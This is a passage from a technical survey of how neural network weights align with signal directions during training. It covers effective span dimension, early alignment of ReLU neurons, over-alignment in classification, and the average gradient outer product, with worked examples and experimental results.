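If D is the effective span dimension, keeping the best number of leading directions gives an error between (D − 1)τ and 2Dτ. A second theorem shows that, over all targets whose effective span dimension is at most K, the lowest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, even one that ignores the kernel, is Kτ, up to a constant factor.

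For example, let τ = 0.001 and let five directions carry a signal of θ² = 0.2 each. If these directions have the five largest eigenvalues, the effective span dimension is 5, and keeping five directions gives an error of 0.005. If they instead have the 96th to 100th largest eigenvalues, the effective span dimension is 100 and the best error is 0.1. The kernel can have the same eigenvalues in both cases, so measures that depend only on the eigenvalues, such as the usual effective rank, can't distinguish them.

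Training can lower the effective span dimension by moving the signal directions up the order. Huang and colleagues study this in a model that keeps the eigenfunctions fixed and learns only the eigenvalues. In its simplest version, the estimate of θⱼ is a product aβ, where a² is the learned eigenvalue, which starts at λⱼ, and β starts at zero. Gradient flow conserves a² − β², as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. If z is the noisy observation of θⱼ, training to the end gives the eigenvalue

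a² = ½(λⱼ + √(λⱼ² + 4z²)).

The eigenvalue a² of a signal direction with z² = 0.2 grows from 0.01 to 0.45. The eigenvalue of a noise direction with z² = 0.001 grows only from 0.02 to 0.04, so the signal overtakes it. But a² can never fall below its starting value, so a noise direction that starts at 1 stays ahead of this signal direction.

Adding another factor, b, to the estimate reduces this problem. The estimate becomes abβ, with learned eigenvalue (ab)², and b starts at 0.1 in every direction. The eigenvalue for the noise direction with λⱼ = 1 then starts at 0.01 and ends at about 0.04, while the eigenvalue for the signal direction ends at about 0.35. Both factors have to grow for an eigenvalue to become large, which favours directions with a strong signal.

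For models with at least one such additional factor, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4/n, the effective span dimension at a specified later time is no larger than before. This guarantees that alignment does not get worse, but not that it improves. The theorem requires a clear gap between strong and weak signals, no near-ties among the strong signals, and an initial order that does not rank too many of them low. Huang and colleagues do not prove a result for the case where the eigenfunctions themselves rotate, as in most of the networks above, but they give experimental evidence for it from a deep linear network.

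In experiments with 5,000 directions, 15 of which carried signal, training changed almost nothing when the signal directions already had the largest eigenvalues. When they started lower in the eigenvalue order, the effective span dimension fell during training, and it fell more when the starting order was worse. The estimation error fell along with it. Models with more factors started to improve later but reached a lower effective span dimension.

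### ReLU neurons that all turn the same way

Early alignment can also remove directions that the network needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, show how this happens in two-layer ReLU networks. While the output is negligible, the gradient for a neuron with weights w is proportional to

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yx, summed over the examples with w·x > 0.

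The vector D(w) changes only when the neuron becomes active or inactive on some example. Neurons turn toward a small number of stable directions, called extremal vectors, where D(w) is parallel to w. Neurons with negative output weights turn the opposite way.

Their general theorem includes a lower bound on alignment. For an initialisation scale α below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width, and any δ below ⅓, the alignment phase lasts for a time

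δ ln(1/α)/D_max,

where D_max is the greatest length of D(w). At the end of this phase, a neuron's cosine with its extremal vector D, up to sign, is at least

1 − Cα^(δ‖D‖/D_max),

and all the weights are still small. The theorem assumes that the neurons' motion has no saddle points. It leaves out neurons that start almost opposite to their gradient, and neurons that are inactive on every example, which never move.

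An example with three data points shows the harm. Take the inputs −0.95, 0 and 0.95 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, and give each input a second coordinate of 1 so that neurons can have a bias. Two ReLU neurons, one rising to the left and one to the right, can fit these points exactly. But the only extremal vector is the average of yx over all three points. A neuron along this vector is active on all three points, and every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on some point turns toward it. Together these neurons act as a single linear neuron, and training ends at the least-squares line, which predicts 0.7 for all three points.

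A positive neuron active only on the left or only on the right would still reduce the loss, but after the alignment phase no neuron points in such a direction. Neurons with negative output weights can't reduce the loss. They could lower the prediction at the middle point, where it is too high, but they would also lower it at the outer points, where it is already too low, and this would do at least as much harm as the change at the middle point does good.

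Boursier and Flammarion prove this failure for a range of similar data sets and for networks of any width, as long as α is below a fixed threshold. In their simulation, the neurons had aligned after about 3,000 steps, and the network was still at the least-squares line after two million. Earlier theorems had guaranteed that infinitely wide networks reach a perfect fit, but they assumed smooth activations or infinite data. The proof also requires each neuron's output weight to be at least as large as its hidden weights at initialization, which keeps the sign of the output weight fixed. Without this condition, some output weights change sign early in training, and the network fits the three points.

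### When a worse fit predicts better

When labels are noisy, being unable to fit every example can be an advantage. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) considers a linear target with noise. With few examples, D(w) depends heavily on individual data points. If the inputs are mutually perpendicular, which requires n ≤ d, the number of extremal vectors is of order 2ⁿ. The neurons can then spread over many directions and later fit the noise. With many examples, D(w) approaches its average over all possible data, with an error of order √(d ln n/n) for every w at once. Only two main directions remain, one for each sign of the output weight.

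When n is at least of order d³ log d, a network of any width trained from a small initialisation provably converges to a combination of two ReLU neurons, each equal to the least-squares fit on one half of the data. The combined predictor is almost linear, and its error is of order d/n. This agrees with the formula at the start of the section when k = d and the features capture the whole signal. The network does not fit the noise even after infinite training, so early stopping is unnecessary.

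The proof relies on restrictive assumptions, including symmetric inputs that keep a minimum distance from the boundary where the target changes sign. The experiments used ordinary Gaussian inputs in five dimensions and 10,000 hidden neurons. Below about 3,000 examples, the trained networks fitted the training data exactly and had a much higher test error than least squares. With more examples, they no longer fitted the noise, and their test error came close to the noise level. The share of neurons whose absolute cosine with the least-squares direction was above 0.9 rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000.

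The required number of examples grows quickly with the dimension d. For d = 100, d³ ln d is about 4.6 million, leaving out the constant. The benefit also depends on the target being simple. In the three-point example, the part of the data that the network could not fit was the signal.

### Over-alignment

Even in a simple classification problem, neurons can align too closely with a direction that is slightly wrong. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) consider two classes centred at s and −s, with Gaussian noise around each centre. From a small initialisation α, the neurons that respond to the positive class turn toward the average of its training examples, which differs from s because the data are finite. They prove that the angle between these neurons and the average is at most of order √α by the end of the alignment phase. They also argue, with support from simulations,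 that the angle then changes little until training reaches a chosen loss.

A smaller α thus confines the weights to a narrower cone around the sample average. If the cone excludes s, even the best predictor inside it makes more errors than the optimal classifier. The paper calls these extra errors over-alignment. A large enough α widens the cone to include s, but leaves more room for the network to end up at a poor predictor inside it, which the paper calls over-fitting. An intermediate α balances over-alignment against over-fitting.

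Yeom and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 50 examples in 128 dimensions, centres of length 1.5, noise of variance 1 in each coordinate and 64 hidden units. In this setting, an average of 25 positive examples typically lies about 56 degrees from the true direction. The excess error was lowest at an intermediate initialisation scale. With far more data, the average approaches s and the best α tends to zero, so stronger alignment is better. The theorem also assumes that any two training examples have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one otherwise. Yeom and colleagues did not impose this condition in the simulation.

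In a second set of experiments, they trained four standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. They multiplied the network's output by a factor c and divided the learning rate by c, so a smaller c means stronger feature learning. They used plain stochastic gradient descent for 80 epochs, without data augmentation or weight decay, and compared only settings that reached more than 99% training accuracy with all three random seeds.

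An intermediate c gave the best test accuracy for every network. In one case on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 53.57% at the default c = 1 to 59.76% at c = 1/16. This gain came from strengthening feature learning, so it shows how much accuracy the network lost at the default from too little feature learning, not from over-alignment. The evidence for over-alignment is that accuracy declined when c was below its best value. This decline is consistent with over-alignment but doesn't establish it as the cause, because the experiments recorded accuracy and not the angle between learned and true directions.

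The choice of c also mattered more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing how many input coordinates were active in an image generator that created pictures of ten dog breeds. The advantage of the best c over other values grew as this number rose from 32 to 128. In smaller networks, the best c fell as the training set grew, as the theory predicts.

### Measuring alignment when the signal is unknown

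The simulations above compare the weights with known signal directions. On real data, nobody knows these directions, but the trained network's sensitivity to its inputs gives an estimate. The average gradient outer product is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input x, and the sum runs over the data. If f depends on the input only through v·x, every gradient is a multiple of v, so G is a multiple of vvᵀ. If f depends on r directions, G has rank at most r, and its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the directions that f uses.

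Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain how G is related to the weights. If W is the first weight matrix, the chain rule gives

G = WᵀHW,

where H is the average outer product of the output's gradients with respect to the inputs of the hidden units. They compare G with the Gram matrix WᵀW by the matrix cosine from the opening section.

They tested it on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ with Gaussian inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the target's gradient outer product is zero outside the top-left 5 × 5 block, which has 2 on the diagonal and 0 or 1 elsewhere. After training, both G and WᵀW resembled this matrix, and the cosine between them was 0.93. To check whether the agreement was automatic, they replaced H with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The cosine fell to 0.53, so a large part of the agreement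 came from H and W aligning with each other during training.

This agreement can appear very early. Beaglehole and colleagues replace W by its change since initialisation in both WᵀW and G. The resulting matrices start at zero, and their first nonzero time derivatives are proportional to

XᵀYTYX and XᵀYT²YX.

The rows of X are the inputs, Y is the diagonal matrix of labels, and T is the kernel matrix of the output's gradients with respect to the hidden units' inputs. The formulas assume squared loss and an initial output of zero. If the two-layer network is infinitely wide and the inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, a constant term dominates T, so both derivatives become nearly proportional to qqᵀ, where q is again the correlation of inputs with labels. The cosine between the derivatives provably tends to 1 if the target has a linear part and n lies between slightly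 more than d and slightly less than d².

A high cosine does not always develop. When Beaglehole and colleagues started training from large weights, WᵀW stayed close to the identity and G picked up only a little of the signal. When they forced the first layer to move by a fixed amount at each step and slowed the other layers, the agreement returned and both matrices moved closer to the target's. They also constructed data for which the two derivatives have a low cosine, so the early agreement does not hold for all data.

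A cosine of 1 shows that the weights match the directions the network uses, but those directions can still be wrong. For a linear predictor w·x, G is exactly wwᵀ whether or not w is close to the true direction. An over-aligned classifier can therefore have a clean, low-rank G with the wrong leading eigenvectors. If the target is roughly linear, held-out data can reveal the error. When regression on the inputs projected onto the leading eigenvectors of G predicts new examples worse than a well-tuned regression on all the inputs, those eigenvectors miss part of the signal.
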